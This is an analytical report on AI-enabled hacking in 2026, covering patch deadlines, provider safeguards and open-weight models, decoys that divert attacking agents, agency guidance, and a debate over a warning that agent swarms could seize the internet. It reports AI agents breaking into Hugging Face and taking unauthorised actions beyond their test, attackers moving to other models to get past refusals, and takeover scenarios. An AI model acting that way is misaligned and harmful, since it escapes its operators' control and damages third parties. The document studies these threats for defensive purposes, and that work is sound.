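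At one large agency that CISA analysed, only 1 percent of flaws needed a fix within three days, and 60 percent could wait for the next system upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, expects three-day deadlines to be more frequent than that and doubts that over a hundred agencies can meet them. The fourth criterion also weakens the scheme, because a dangerous flaw may get a longer deadline until somebody reports an attack, and by then an agent could have used it against many victims.

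The directive does not bind private companies, although CISA encourages them to follow it. But FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services sold to the American government, made its own matching rules mandatory for providers from the same date.

### What model providers can stop

A company that rents out a model and runs it on computers it controls can see how customers use it, have it refuse dangerous requests, and close accounts. Verizon and Anthropic studied 793 attackers whom Anthropic had acted against between March 2025 and February 2026. According to *2026 DBIR AI as catalyst*, the median attacker had sought help with about 15 of the attack techniques in MITRE's catalogue. This suggests that Anthropic often acted only after an attacker had asked for help with many techniques, though it doesn't show how much help the attackers got.

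An attacker blocked by one provider can try another model. Sabin reports that, according to Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, attackers who ran into Claude's safeguards switched to open-weight models in a number of cases. Without a count, people outside Anthropic can't tell how common this is. Switching can also hold an attacker back, as it did the BOSSAI operator.

Closing an account also doesn't stop a system that no longer depends on it. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that in one surveillance case Anthropic disclosed, the operators ran the finished system on local models, so it kept working after the ban.

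The developer of an open-weight model has hardly any of these controls. It can't take copies back, and users can often remove the refusals it trained into the model. Some models refuse little to begin with. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks that the safety non-profit SaferAI gave it (The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*).

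The protection that providers can offer therefore depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that, as of October 2026, the best open-weight model in its comparison, GLM-5.3, scored about as well in cybersecurity as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had published a similar estimate in July. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models lag the frontier by four months on short tasks that test single skills and by almost seven months on long attacks against a simulated company network. The lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI is less certain of the result for long attacks because it used only a few networks. It also found the open-weight models much cheaper to run.

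Epoch and AISI used different tests, so Epoch's slightly higher figure doesn't mean the lag grew between July and October. AISI also warned that its estimate couldn't be used to predict whether open-weight models would match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April.

On at least one task, an open-weight model has since come close. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks from Firefox fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. That was less than five months after Xiao and colleagues published their results with a model that only selected organisations could use.

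Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concludes that strong hacking abilities can no longer be reserved for well-meaning users. He thinks a joint warning in June from the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand rests on the same belief. His conclusion is probably right over a year or two, but a six-month delay still has some value, because it is more than four times the 43 days that organisations typically take to patch. Defenders benefit only if somebody uses the stronger models to find flaws first and customers then install the fixes, and Verizon's figures on the second step are not encouraging.

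### When safeguards block the defenders

Refusals can also hinder people who are under attack. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, its staff first sent the attack logs to commercial models. The logs were full of real attack commands and malicious code, so the providers' filters blocked the requests. Hugging Face explained that the filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines, and it helped them work out what had happened.

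OpenAI had reduced its models' refusals for the test in which they attacked Hugging Face, while Hugging Face had to work with the filters on. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, finds this imbalance infuriating and thinks that restrictions meant to make people safer may be making them less safe.

One case can't establish that, and Hugging Face recovered quickly from the refusals. But its business is hosting open-weight models, and it knew how to run one. A hospital's IT department might lose days in the same position. The providers also have a real problem, because an attacker can claim to be investigating an attack as easily as a defender can.

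Governments can also impose restrictions. In June 2026 Anthropic temporarily took two advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline to comply with American export controls. UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, reports that executives and experts, including people from Adobe and Nvidia, asked the government to lift the controls because they said the controls would ultimately help America's adversaries.

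Trusted-access programmes are the main attempt to give defenders more access to AI models. The provider checks who a customer is and what work it does, then lets it use a model with fewer restrictions or one that isn't on general sale. In Anthropic's Project Glasswing, roughly 50 partners used Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software, according to *AI now finds software vulnerabilities faster than they get patched*. Anthropic published the first results in May. Hugging Face still met refusals in July, so these programmes had evidently not reached everyone who might need them.

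A defender would have to join before an attack, because checking an applicant takes time that a victim doesn't have. Trusted accounts would also be worth stealing, because an attacker with a trusted customer's key might get the same relaxed treatment until someone noticed.

### Decoys that divert agents

Honeypots have mostly served to observe attackers, but a decoy can also protect the real system. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) tested a decoy that moves attackers to a copy of the website they are attacking. Before any attack, an AI model reads the website's code, marks the parts that look risky and plants bait, such as fake pages and credentials. Once a visitor takes the bait or attacks a marked part, a separate program sends all their later requests to the copy. The copy contains a fake secret and has no connection to the real data.

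The researchers used web applications with known serious flaws but did not tell the attackers what the flaws were. One attacker was an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8. The other was ARTEX, a free framework that runs a team of agents. Its author released it in July 2026, criminals and spies were using it by late August, and the author withdrew it in October.

| Attacker | Applications | Break-ins without the decoy | Break-ins with the decoy |
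|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| ARTEX | 20 new ones | 15 | 0 |

The last row is the most persuasive because the researchers had developed the decoy on the first 40 applications. The zeros are less certain than they look. In the second row, only 31 of ARTEX's 40 attempts against the decoy were valid. ARTEX broke into none of the 30 applications where it had succeeded without the decoy and made a valid attempt with it, but that result is still statistically compatible with a true break-in rate of up to 11.6 percent.

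In about half of ARTEX's runs against decoys, its attack succeeded, but only against the copy. It also reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks, which would have given a real operator false information. An attacker can still do harm before the program identifies it, which for ARTEX typically took about six requests and less than 30 seconds. Preparing a decoy cost $2.00 to $2.40 per application and took 7 to 16 minutes.

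Roh and colleagues did not compare the decoy with blocking the same visitors, so their results don't show that diverting attackers is better. They also kept only one attempt per application, and the system never had to tell several visitors apart. A harmless program that browsed the sites was never diverted in 117 runs, but it didn't log in, search or upload files as customers do. A customer the system mistook for an attacker would have been stuck on the fake site.

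Roh and colleagues describe two related systems that had very different results. AgentSnare lures agents towards a fake machine, and no attacker exploited the real target in 15 tasks, even with three attempts at each. AgentTrap places decoys beside the vulnerable part of a site, and reduced the attackers' success rate only from 95.8 percent to 79.2 percent. Both leave the real flaw exploitable, so they protect it only while the agent pursues the decoy.

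A decoy could be most useful during the patch gap, when a flaw is public and the company is still testing the fix. But the decoy has to be in place beforehand, and the company needs access to the application's code.

### Advice for companies that deploy agents

In May 2026 six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States published joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). It advises companies to consider whether they need an agent at all. For repetitive work, a company may find a less risky tool, or find that the process has too little value to keep.

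Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) added more specific advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had authorised. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* summarises it. The NCSC tells companies not to rely only on a model's built-in safeguards, because these can fail. It recommends giving each agent its own identity and only the credentials its task requires, preferably ones that expire soon. Higher-risk agents should run in a sandbox that blocks network connections unless the company has approved them. A named person should be responsible for the agent, and the company should record the agent's actions and be able to stop it immediately.

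At Priya's firm, this would mean giving the assistant its own account instead of hers. For the tile job, the account might have access to one folder and the calendar, and only until that evening. The assistant could still follow an instruction planted in the supplier's brochure, but it could no longer reach the firm's other files. The firm's records would also show which actions were the assistant's. This is less convenient, since somebody has to decide what each job needs, and Priya might have connected everything to avoid such decisions.

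Cunningham (2026), in *AI Agents*, says that security teams will recognise most of these recommendations. She argues that companies must also monitor what agents do after deployment, because permissions are based on guesses about how people will use them. Her employer, Darktrace, sells software that watches for unusual behaviour, so the argument suits its business, but the incidents at AI companies support it. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them* says that AISI credited human review and good security practice with limiting the damage when its own test agents took unauthorised actions online.

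All of this is advice. The NCSC calls its August text interim and plans to replace it with formal guidance. Earlier advice, covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, refers to ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard for securing AI systems. Standards are binding only when a law or contract requires them. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would create legal duties, but it was not yet law in May 2026, when the government carried it over to the next session of Parliament (Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026)).

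The open letter of 27 August is not binding either. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and OODA Loop's *'We have a limited window'* puts the total at 116 organisations. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) describes the letter as a warning that organisations have only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks.

OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* asks every organisation to treat its worst weaknesses as urgently as an incident already under way. If patching a system would interrupt an essential service, the organisation should protect the system in other ways and check that those protections work. The letter asks governments to pay for defence at places such as hospitals and water utilities, and to expand trusted access. It asks security companies to judge progress by how many organisations they protect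 and how quickly they contain attacks, which would be more informative than the number of attacks blocked.

The letter is vaguer about what the signatories will do. It calls on AI companies for "significant funding" but names no sum or deadline. According to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), which summarises the Axios article, AI companies should give defenders their most capable response models during major incidents, which is what Hugging Face had lacked a month earlier. The text on OpenAI's website asks only for "responsible model access". Many of the signatories also sell the AI and security products that the letter urges others to adopt. But its first requests are to fix old flaws and cut excessive permissions, which a company can start doing without buying anything from them.

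## Whether the threat grows step by step or will jump

In August, the signatories of the open letter said organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. In early October, Jack Cable told Sabin that AI models were largely exploiting types of weakness defenders had known about for decades. Both claims could be true, because attacks on familiar types of weakness can still increase very quickly.

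### Four claims about the threat

People who argue about AI and hacking often run four claims together:

- The threat is present: AI agents already break into real systems.
- The threat is incremental: agents add to older threats by degrees.
- The threat is a new class: agents can do harm that had no earlier equivalent.
- A leap is near: agents' abilities will soon rise abruptly.

Hardly anyone still disputes that the threat is present, but that is compatible with every claim about how it will grow. If agents are breaking into companies today, they could improve slowly from here or become far more capable by next summer.

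Calling the threat "incremental" can mean that agents do what human attackers already did, or that the threat grows gradually. Mirai used familiar kinds of attack, but it spread to tens of thousands of devices within a day. Prompt injection is closer to the reverse, since it is largely a new kind of attack, but companies become exposed to it only as they connect agents to their email and files.

The threat can therefore grow suddenly even if attackers keep using familiar tactics. Sabin's September article on Dario Amodei's botnet warning concludes that AI makes attacks faster, cheaper and more capable without reinventing the tactics, but this doesn't mean the threat will grow slowly.

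The claims that the threat is incremental and that it is a new class can both be true if they refer to different features. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face with exposed credentials and software flaws, as human intruders do. The new feature was that no person had decided to attack the company.

Britain's NCSC has made statements that suggest gradual growth and others that suggest a jump. In late November 2026, the agency said that none of the weaknesses attackers were exploiting with AI was new, Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. About a week later, in December, it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The November statement is about weaknesses in organisations' systems, while the December one is about how well models can find and exploit such weaknesses.

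### The incremental argument

The case for calling the threat incremental has five premises:

1. Agents already carry out attacks.
2. They use known techniques.
3. They add speed and numbers, and reduce the cost and skill an attack requires.
4. Known defences work against them.
5. Their need for models and computing power limits what they can do.

If all five are true, organisations face a larger version of a problem they already have, and should do what security specialists have long advised. The NCSC takes roughly this view. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, says AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

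Evidence is growing that agents already carry out attacks. Martin reports that the NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, with incidents in several sectors. The attackers mostly used free frameworks built for security testing, especially ARTEX.

But these attacks reflect the models available to attackers, which are less capable than the best ones. According to the NCSC, attackers typically combine the frameworks with cheap open-weight models or with access bought from illegal resellers. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind, as Epoch AI estimated, attackers who depend on them will not have the abilities of OpenAI's autumn 2026 models until the spring or summer of 2027. The attacks of late 2026 are therefore a poor basis for predicting those of the following summer.

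The premise that the attacks use known techniques has strong support from people who have studied the incidents, including Cable. Michael Morgenstern, a partner at DayBlink Consulting, told Sabin that none of the attacks was new, "but now a single person with AI can run them at scale."

A flaw can be of a familiar type and still be undiscovered. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that Horne credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. Most of the Linux flaws were probably of types that programmers have understood for years. It's good that developers found them, but the number also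 suggests how many flaws an attacker with similar tools might find first.

Few people dispute that agents add speed and numbers. The objection to the view that the threat grows step by step is that enough of either can change the outcome. Jack Nelson, head of security at the software company Ivanti, told Sabin that thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions at machine speed could cause meaningful disruption. Suppose a response team can investigate 20 incidents a week. If incidents rise from 18 a week to 22, an increase of less than a quarter, the team goes from keeping up to falling two further behind every week.

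Known defences work against agents if organisations apply them in time. Horne said the danger came from weaknesses that organisations had "tolerated for far too long". An organisation that has put off the basic work for years is unlikely to finish it in a few months, even though the work is familiar.

Defenders also find it harder to use AI than attackers do, as Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Chismon expects AI-enabled attacks to grow as automated defences struggle to keep pace, which seems right for the next year or so. A criminal whose agent crashes a stranger's server loses one target, but if a hospital's defensive agent crashes the hospital's own server, patients may suffer, so the hospital has good reason to limit what the agent may do without approval.

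The limits that models and computing power set are real, as Rob T. Lee argued, but theft and falling prices weaken them.

Together, the premises are good evidence that the nature of the threat changes step by step. They are much weaker evidence about how fast the threat will grow, because the first four could all stay true while the number of successful attacks rose tenfold in a month. Only the limit on computing power bears directly on speed, and it is the premise most likely to weaken.

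### Amodei's warning

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, that his "worry" is that within 6–12 months a swarm of agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". He puts the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars but does not predict that this will happen.

He gives two reasons. He says AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. He also cites the Hugging Face incident. The agents did little damage, but he thinks a more capable swarm with "a similar level of misalignment" could have caused a catastrophe.

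Amodei assumes that agents will keep behaving as people have already seen them behave, but with greater ability. The argument doesn't require them to become more hostile, so anyone who accepts that models are improving should take at least part of it seriously. But the entire internet is a far larger target than Hugging Face, and the argument relies on unstated assumptions about capability, motive, computing power and the variety of networks.

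The Hugging Face agents controlled a few dozen servers for about two days. A swarm that took over the internet would have to break into a vast number of systems of many different kinds. To persist as a botnet, it would also have to keep control of them while their owners, internet providers and governments tried to remove it. There is much less public evidence that agents can keep control of systems than that they can break into them.

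The premise about motive is probably the weakest. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, and agents with that goal have no obvious use for millions of cameras and routers. Amodei could reply that extra machines help with almost any goal, since they provide computing power and make a swarm harder to shut down. That is possible, but the agents in July captured only machines that helped with their task.

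Humans could supply the motive instead. This would most likely be a government at war or someone who wanted destruction for its own sake, since criminals who rent out botnets need a working internet to make money. In that case the main danger would be misuse, and misalignment would matter less than Amodei suggests.

Other researchers find it increasingly plausible that AI could break away and pursue its own agenda, according to the Associated Press' *Worries About an AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* (2026). But an AI with its own agenda would not necessarily have a reason to seize the internet.

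Computing power is another obstacle. OpenAI's agents ran on OpenAI's own computers, but a swarm that had to survive its developer's efforts to stop it would have to run its models elsewhere, as the laboratory worm did, and would need machines with powerful processors.

Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the security company iVerify, told Sabin that taking over the entire internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive, even for AI agents, because it runs on so many different networks and technologies. Existing botnets are far from that scale. The four botnets in the March takedown had over three million devices between them, about 0.3 percent of the billion phones or accounts that Calif thought a worm like WeWorm could reach on one messaging app.

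WeWorm also shows the weakness of Dhamani's objection. Phones on very different networks can run the same software, so one flaw may let an attacker into a billion of them. But one fix can also protect them all, as it did when Tencent blocked the worm.

Dhamani thinks it is more useful to ask what "take over" means in practice. If it means controlling most connected devices, Amodei's timetable looks very unlikely. If it means an agent-run botnet of several million devices that survives repeated takedowns, the timetable is much more plausible, because human criminals have already managed something close to that. Disrupting a few suppliers on which thousands of companies depend might do comparable damage with far fewer machines. Amodei's phrase covers all three, and his damage estimate does not distinguish between them.

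Greg Notch, chief technology officer at the security company Expel, called the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched". He complained to Sabin that anyone can invent science-fiction plots if they don't have to show how the concept becomes reality. Amodei's essay does skip most of the steps, which is a reason for doubt but doesn't show that they are impossible. After the Hugging Face incident, it is also hard to call every malicious swarm far-fetched.

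Sabin adds that the agents in that incident were in a hacking test with their safeguards off, which matters for estimating how often ordinary agents would behave this way. It is a weaker reply to Amodei's worry about the same behaviour in stronger models, because developers will presumably keep testing those models with safeguards off.

Posts about the essay had more than 70 million views within about three days, according to 字母榜's *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), a Chinese article on the warning. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, accepts that anxiety about AI is rational but calls the previous ten days of conversation "absurd and irresponsible". Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei within hours on the need "to pace the frontier". Altman's agreement on this remedy does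 not show that he expects agents to control the internet soon, because there are many other reasons to support slower development.

Amodei's forecast covers March to September 2027, so it is still open. The absence of a takeover by then would not refute it, since he wrote only that a swarm "could be capable" of one. His warning would gain a lot of support if agents beat well-defended networks while people were trying to stop them, or if a worm that carries its own model spread outside a laboratory across several types of device. If neither happens by the end of that period, his timetable was probably too short.

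The warning also depends on what developers do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) says the risks of AI depend heavily on people's choices and rejects the idea that it carries a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks AI will be among the best tools for defending against AI that others misuse or build carelessly, and he argues for slowing AI development rather than stopping it. If companies slow down and nothing happens, people will disagree about whether the precautions worked or the danger was never there.

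British officials have made a narrower forecast. According to the headline of the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), the United Kingdom faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. This forecast is easier to check than Amodei's, allows more time, and requires only that attacks occur, not that they succeed everywhere.

### What the British tests show

Amodei's claim about faster progress is easier to test than his claim about the internet. AISI has run models against simulated company networks throughout 2026. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI estimates the attack would take a person 20 hours.

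| Model | Simulated network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | Never finished; 16 of 32 steps on average |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | Finished 3 of 10 attempts; 22 steps on average |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | Finished 6 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | Never finished |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Finished every completed run |
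| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Finished all 12 runs |

The Decoder reports the result for the later version of Mythos Preview, which was also the first model to complete both of the networks AISI was using at the time. The April version had failed to complete the other network, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment.

AISI then built harder networks in consultation with the NCSC. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and whose designers did not deliberately leave a way in. The models therefore found routes that AISI had not placed there, which makes the result much more impressive than solving a network designed to be solvable. AISI calls it evidence of a rapid advance since April.

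Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing power. The model succeeded in all twelve attempts, which is statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74 percent, though even that rate would be very useful to an attacker.

The conditions favoured the models. AISI switched off their safeguards, no security team was trying to stop them, and a setup error gave them extra starting access. Thesis9 concludes that the test does not show that someone could use the public version to break into a real company. That's correct, though the lack of safeguards matters less in the long run, since open-weight models with similar abilities will probably follow.

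The lack of active defenders is the more important limitation. In April, AISI warned that its simulated networks did not penalise a model for setting off alarms, and said it planned to test models against active monitoring and real-time responses. Zero Energy has stronger security measures than The Last Ones, but it still has no active defenders. An agent that makes thousands of noisy attempts may therefore do well there but badly at a company where someone notices the first hundred.

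The setup error makes it harder to say how well GPT-6.2 Astra would have done from an ordinary starting position. It affects the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol less if both had the same head start. The success rate rose from zero to 100% between the two generations, but a pass-or-fail test can make a modest improvement look like a leap because it doesn't show how close Sol came to finishing.

Measurements over longer periods show the speed of change better. METR reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer set of harder tasks.

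A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold in a year. From 27 hours in November 2026, it would reach about 55 hours when Amodei's period begins in March 2027, and about 175 hours, or more than four working weeks, when it ends in September. However, most of METR's tasks involve software, and none of this measures how well an agent can keep its access to a network while the owner tries to remove it.

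The doubling seems to be getting faster. According to Tokenfeed, an unsigned page and a weak source, AISI in February 2026 shortened its estimate of how long AI's cyber abilities take to double from eight months to 4.7. Doubling every eight months multiplies ability by about 2.8 in a year, and doubling every 4.7 months by about 5.9. AISI and METR measure different things, so their figures don't form one series. Still, the figures fit slow, even growth less well than they fit Amodei's claim that progress has sped up.

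### How steady growth can produce a jump

Steady growth can still catch defenders by surprise. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer". AISI's staff measure AI's cyber abilities for a living and had seen the earlier results, so companies that follow AI less closely are likely to be even more surprised.

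The threat could jump partly because an attack takes many steps. If an agent must complete 32 steps in a row and one failure ends the attempt, a small gain in reliability at each step greatly raises its chance of completing the attack.

| Success rate on each step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

An agent whose reliability on each step rises from 90 to 99 percent goes from almost always failing to usually succeeding at the whole attack. On this simple model, the April version of Mythos Preview, which finished 3 attempts in 10, was about 96.3 percent reliable on each step, and the later version, which finished 6 in 10, was about 98.4 percent reliable. Doubling the number of completed attacks therefore took a gain of about two percentage points per step.

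Real attacks don't fit this model exactly, because some steps are much harder than others and an agent can often retry or take another route. The model predicts that the April version would complete about 18 steps on average, while AISI observed 22. Though rough, it explains how an AI system can look harmless in one test and dangerous in the next without any sudden discovery in between.

Cost can have a similar effect. Suppose an extortionist expects one small company in a hundred to pay $10,000, so that each attempt brings in $100 on average. At $168 per attempt, AISI's median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra, the extortionist would lose money and leave small companies alone. At $50, attacking all of them would be profitable. If costs fell 13-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI found for benchmarks, the cost per attempt would drop from $168 to $100 in less than three months.

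Companies differ in how much they would pay and how well they protect themselves, so they would not all become worthwhile targets at the same time. The total number of attacks might then rise steeply but without a sudden jump. Any one company, however, might go from attracting no serious attackers to attracting several within a few months, even though nothing about the company had changed.

Free software can make the threat grow more abruptly by bringing many attackers up to the same level at once. Criminals and spies began using ARTEX, a free framework, within about two months of its release. Such frameworks can also make an existing model more dangerous.

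Defenders could also experience a jump if attacks became faster than their patching. A company that installs fixes within a week will notice little difference as attackers' preparation time falls from a month to eight days, but a further fall to six days would put it at risk.

### How fast the effects arrive

Some researchers expect capability to matter less than this suggests. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI has effects. They expect abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, though they don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

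This argument applies unevenly to hacking. AI is strongest at tasks with checkable results, and breaking in is one of them, since a password either works or doesn't. Deciding whom to extort, negotiating with them and laundering the money are more open-ended, and a criminal group whose agents break into ten times as many systems may not be able to do ten times as much of this other work. The BOSSAI operator already received more reports than one person could handle. These bottlenecks should slow crime for profit, but they would hardly slow someone who only wanted to destroy data.

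Attackers also have much less organisation to change than their victims. A lone hacktivist can adopt a new framework in an evening, while a hospital may need budget approval, testing and a maintenance window to replace one old server. If the speed of organisational change limits how quickly AI has an effect, attackers could benefit from a new model months before most defenders have adapted. Kapoor and colleagues would probably agree, since they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

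In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also describes political institutions as slow to respond to AI, but he draws the opposite lesson. Slow institutions delay AI's effects where those effects depend on institutions adopting it, but make them worse where criminals or overreaching agents can act without waiting. Amodei's concern is the second case, which seems more relevant to cyberattacks, at least until defenders can use AI as freely as attackers.

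So far, harm has lagged behind ability, though not by long. In June, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI would transform hacking and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months." Software makers then released fixes at record rates, but by late September, Martin reported, attacks had not risen comparably. In early November, experts had still seen no rise in exploitation to match the number of flaws being discovered.

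The NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks three weeks later. The two statements are compatible because some attackers may have started using agents for intrusions they would otherwise have carried out by hand, which would increase AI-assisted attacks without changing the total much. The number of AI-assisted attacks could also still be small if it rose from a very low level.

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that, after AISI's December results, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience now. That advice is sensible whether the next change is gradual or sudden. The speed of change matters mainly for deciding how much to do before there is proof of harm. If attacks grow slowly, a company can watch its own incidents and spend more as they increase, but if attacks jump, that evidence will come too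 late, because replacing old systems takes longer than the jump.
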